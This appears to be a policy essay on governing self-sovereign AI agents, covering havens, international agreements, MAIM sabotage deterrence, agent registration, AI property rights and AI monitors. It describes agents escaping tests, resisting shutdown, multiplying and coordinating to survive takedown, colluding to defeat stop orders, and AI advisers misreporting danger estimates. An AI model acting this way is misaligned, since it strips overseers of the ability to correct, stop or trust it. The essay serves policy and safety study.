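A haven would be less useful to agents if they could run there only on obsolete models. How obsolete depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. For example, the gap could be three months for most work and six and a half months for hacking.

If time horizons double every four months, a model three months behind the leader can handle tasks about 60 per cent as long, and one six and a half months behind can handle tasks about a third as long. The real gap differs between skills and changes with each new release. With gaps of this size, an agent running on an open-weight model would be weaker than the best systems defending against it, but as capable as those systems were a few months earlier.

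A government that learns of a dangerous ability in a closed model may have only a few months before anyone can download a model with the same ability. It could use that time to have companies repair the software that such a model could break into. A national ban on publishing weights would lengthen that time only if other countries did the same. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable systems with open weights. Ball thinks defenders may even need more open-weight models to protect themselves.

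### Agreements between governments

Governments can deal with havens by agreeing on common rules. The SIPRI essay on interacting agents calls for an international response and warns that the opportunity to ensure responsible deployment may soon close. An agreement could commit governments to refuse to host self-sovereign agents, share the addresses of machines running them, and respond to each other's shutdown requests at any hour.

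The fight against Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in 2008, shows how much cooperation this takes. Infected machines checked a list of web addresses each day for new instructions. When defenders began registering those addresses first, the worm's creators released a version that generated 50,000 a day under more than 100 national and other domain endings. Microsoft, security researchers and the registries that run those domains formed a working group to block them. If one registry had refused, the creators could have used an address there to reach the infected machines.

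The Conficker Working Group largely prevented the worm's creators from updating it, but millions of computers remained infected for years. Conficker followed a fixed procedure that defenders could predict once they had studied the code. An AI agent could change its procedure after detecting that the first one had stopped working.

The US and China have shown some signs of common concern. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, which warned that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and named problems of control among the risks. AI was also on the agenda when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. Three American policy specialists who had visited China shortly before the meeting wrote a post for the Institute for Security and Technology urging the two countries to work together on loss of control.

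Summit agendas and declarations of this kind do not oblige governments to act. Six months after the summit, the US issued its rule on renting chips, on the grounds that Chinese companies' access to American computing threatens national security. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether an American proposal to control agents is another attempt to keep China behind.

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they agreed on no way to verify this. An agreement on agents would be even harder to verify. Inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre and perhaps confirm that nobody was training a new model there, but they would struggle to find one agent among thousands of paying customers. Each government could at least warn the other about an agent loose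 on its networks. Even with little trust between them, it would benefit from doing so, since the agent might otherwise come back.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) offer a plan for states that don't trust one another. They expect any state that seems close to dominating the others through AI, or to losing control of it, to face sabotage from its rivals. A rival might secretly spoil a training run and, if that failed, attack the data centre itself. They expect this threat to deter any state from seeking such dominance. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and argue that it already describes the situation of the leading AI powers.

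To keep deterrence stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states tell each other in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside the centres to avoid false alarms.

Nuclear deterrence is an imperfect comparison for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because a nuclear power retaliates after an attack, while MAIM requires a state to strike before the danger is certain. Suppose a state believes that a rival's project has a 10 per cent chance of causing it a loss of 100. Sabotage would halve that chance, reducing the state's expected loss by 5, but would bring retaliation that causes a loss of 4, so the state attacks. If the true chance is 5 per cent, sabotage reduces the expected loss by only 2.5 and the attack is a mistake. An AI adviser that doubled its estimate of the danger could therefore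 start a conflict. Two colluding advisers could instead prevent justified sabotage by each reporting that the other's dangerous project was harmless.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a strategy of deterring AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, is meant for a large project at a known location whose government fears losing it. A self-sovereign agent may rent only one chip in a data center of 10,000. Bombing the building would destroy other customers' work while a copy of the agent kept running elsewhere. A threat of sabotage could still persuade a host state to expel agents. But carrying out the threat against a third country would be an act of war over an agent that the country's government might not have known was there.

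Hendrycks and colleagues propose nonproliferation measures against terrorists and other groups that deterrence won't stop. States would track advanced chips as they track uranium, partly by using chips that report their own location. They would also help developers protect model weights from theft. AI companies would detect and block malicious use, as DNA suppliers refuse orders for known pathogens.

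Comparing AI chips to uranium is optimistic, because a bomb takes kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which few countries can produce, while a small agent needs only one chip of a kind that companies rent out by the hour. Guarding a model's weights helps only until its developer publishes them. Controlling chips and guarding weights would do more to keep rogue groups from the most powerful systems than to keep agents off the internet.

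### Stop them all or register the lawful ones

People who agree that self-sovereign agents will emerge still disagree about whether governments should tolerate any of them. In November 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, by Ben Hayum with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers.

*Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post in the voice of an AI agent, summarises an argument that distinguishes two kinds of agent that run outside human control. A persistent agent has a fixed goal that it can finish, while a sovereign agent pursues its own survival with no end point. A sovereign agent must at least be able to keep its model and compute running and change its own goals. The danger grows if it can also acquire resources, multiply, coordinate with other agents, resist shutdown and improve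 itself.

Hayum and his co-authors define sovereign agents more narrowly than Qu and colleagues define self-sovereign ones. An agent that pays its own bills while translating documents for a fixed purpose could be self-sovereign under Qu's definition but only persistent under Hayum's. The incidents of summer 2026 involved no sovereign agents, since the agents that escaped were trying to complete tests. Hayum and his co-authors treat the incidents as warning shots and write, "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon."

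They want AI companies to test for these abilities and report incidents, and Congress to hold people who release sovereign agents liable for the harm those agents cause. They also call for research on kill switches and for a body modelled on the Conficker group to coordinate a response. These measures would also help against agents that have merely escaped a test, so they make sense even if sovereign agents take longer to arrive than predicted. Kill switches are the least certain to work. A developer can build one into a model it hosts, but anyone who downloads a model's weights may be able to remove it.

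Coordination among agents makes late action much harder. If defenders shut down 990 of 1,000 copies and the remaining ten double every nine days, as the successful agents in the earlier example did, there will be 1,000 again in about 60 days. If the copies warned one another, more than ten would survive. Coordination could also be a problem among the agents that run a government's own data centres. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) argues that agents may be able to defeat a lawful order to stop by acting together, even if none could do so alone.

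Ball considers self-sovereign agents inevitable and expects a complete ban to backfire. He would instead use his system of identifiers to separate agents that obey the law from those that commit crimes. Lawful agents could trade with people, while criminal ones would lose access to legitimate business and have their assets frozen. He would also restrict what even lawful agents could do in the physical world. For example, they couldn't buy houses by default, and they couldn't operate a bulldozer without a person who was responsible for them.

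An agent would register if it could gain more from the lawful market than from secrecy. If lawful work paid a registered agent $4 an hour and the same agent could average $6 from crime, it would gain from registering only if enforcement cut criminal earnings by more than $2 an hour. Ball's incentive therefore depends on good policing, and a haven that buys stolen data would weaken the incentive.

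Registered agents could also work with unregistered ones. A registered agent with a clean record could rent servers for a criminal agent and sell what the criminal agent stole. The register would help investigators follow such deals only if the agents used traceable payments.

Ball suggests that authorities might blacklist every self-sovereign agent based on the same model if enough of them turned to crime. The AI systems that help build new models would then have a reason to align their successors well. But collective punishment can encourage agents to cover for one another. If 1,000 copies each have a surplus of $24 a day, one that reports a crime risks costing the group $24,000 a day, including its own $24. Exempting agents that report crimes would help. Punishing only the agent that committed the crime avoids this problem, but the offender may be able to start a fresh copy under a new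 identity.

### Property rights as a reason for peace

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein go further than Ball in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that people and capable misaligned AI systems would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma. People would want to switch off or retrain a system whose goals differed from theirs, and the system, expecting this, would want to disempower them first.

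Salib and Goldstein would change the payoffs by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A system with these rights could earn what it wanted through many small trades, which would stop if it attacked humans. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one many countries give animals, would do little for human safety because it gives neither side much to gain from the other.

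The argument holds only if people have something that AI systems want to buy. The systems must also believe that a parliament won't take the rights back next year, so humans face a commitment problem. Trade has also failed to prevent war before, as in 1914, when Britain and Germany were important trading partners.

Collusion could make seizing resources more attractive to AI systems than trading. Suppose trade is worth 10 a year to AI systems as a group, and each year counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, so that peace is worth 100 in total. Seizing everything would be worth 300 if it succeeded and leave them with nothing if it failed. They do better by trading unless their chance of success is above one third. A single agent would have almost no chance, but a large group might have a good one. Property rights would let the group's members save up for the attempt, but those savings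 would also give them more to lose. Which effect is larger depends on whether their wealth is in things they could keep after a war, such as chips, or in claims that are worthless without a working legal system, such as shares.

Giving AI agents legal rights would do little to restrain one that already earns more by breaking the law than by trading. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to grant such rights is better suited to systems that people might otherwise provoke into a fight, while Ball's register is meant for deciding which systems may trade at all. A government could combine the two by letting only registered agents enforce contracts.

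### Setting AI systems to watch each other

People may be too slow to supervise thousands of agents, so some researchers hope that rival AI systems will restrain each other. Eric Drexler argued for this approach in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022), on the grounds that collusion is fragile when many systems have different knowledge and goals, can't communicate freely, and can each gain by exposing the others. Developers control most of these conditions, so they could get honest work from systems they don't fully trust.

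How much protection several AI monitors provide depends on whether they fail independently. If each monitor misses 10 per cent of serious violations, only 0.1 per cent will get past three independent monitors, but 10 per cent will still get past three copies that make the same mistakes. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as models became more capable, so using different developers' models helps less than it might seem.

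The attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents cooperated and none alerted a person, is discouraging for Drexler's approach, but it met few of his conditions. Most of the agents were copies of one model, they could leave each other messages, and nobody had offered them a reward for reporting. A fairer test would give agents from different developers conflicting tasks, reward accurate reports, and plant some violations to see which monitors failed to report them. Planted violations would also let a government measure how often its monitors fail before it relies on them.

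States would have to set up such checks while they still controlled the systems. A government can choose which agents review its procurement or guard its networks, but it can't stop two self-sovereign agents in another country from talking to each other. The government could offer those agents rewards for information, as police do with criminals. This works better if the agents expect to receive them and believe that their partners are considering the same offer.

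Even reliable monitors need someone with the authority to act on their reports. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to govern their own agents strictly, but nobody to be able to settle disputes between them. Baronchelli would rather divide the powers among different institutions, as markets do. For example, a stock exchange can halt trading, but only a court can send a trader to prison. An agent that had won over one institution would still have to deal with the others, unless the institutions had all delegated their work to copies of the same model.
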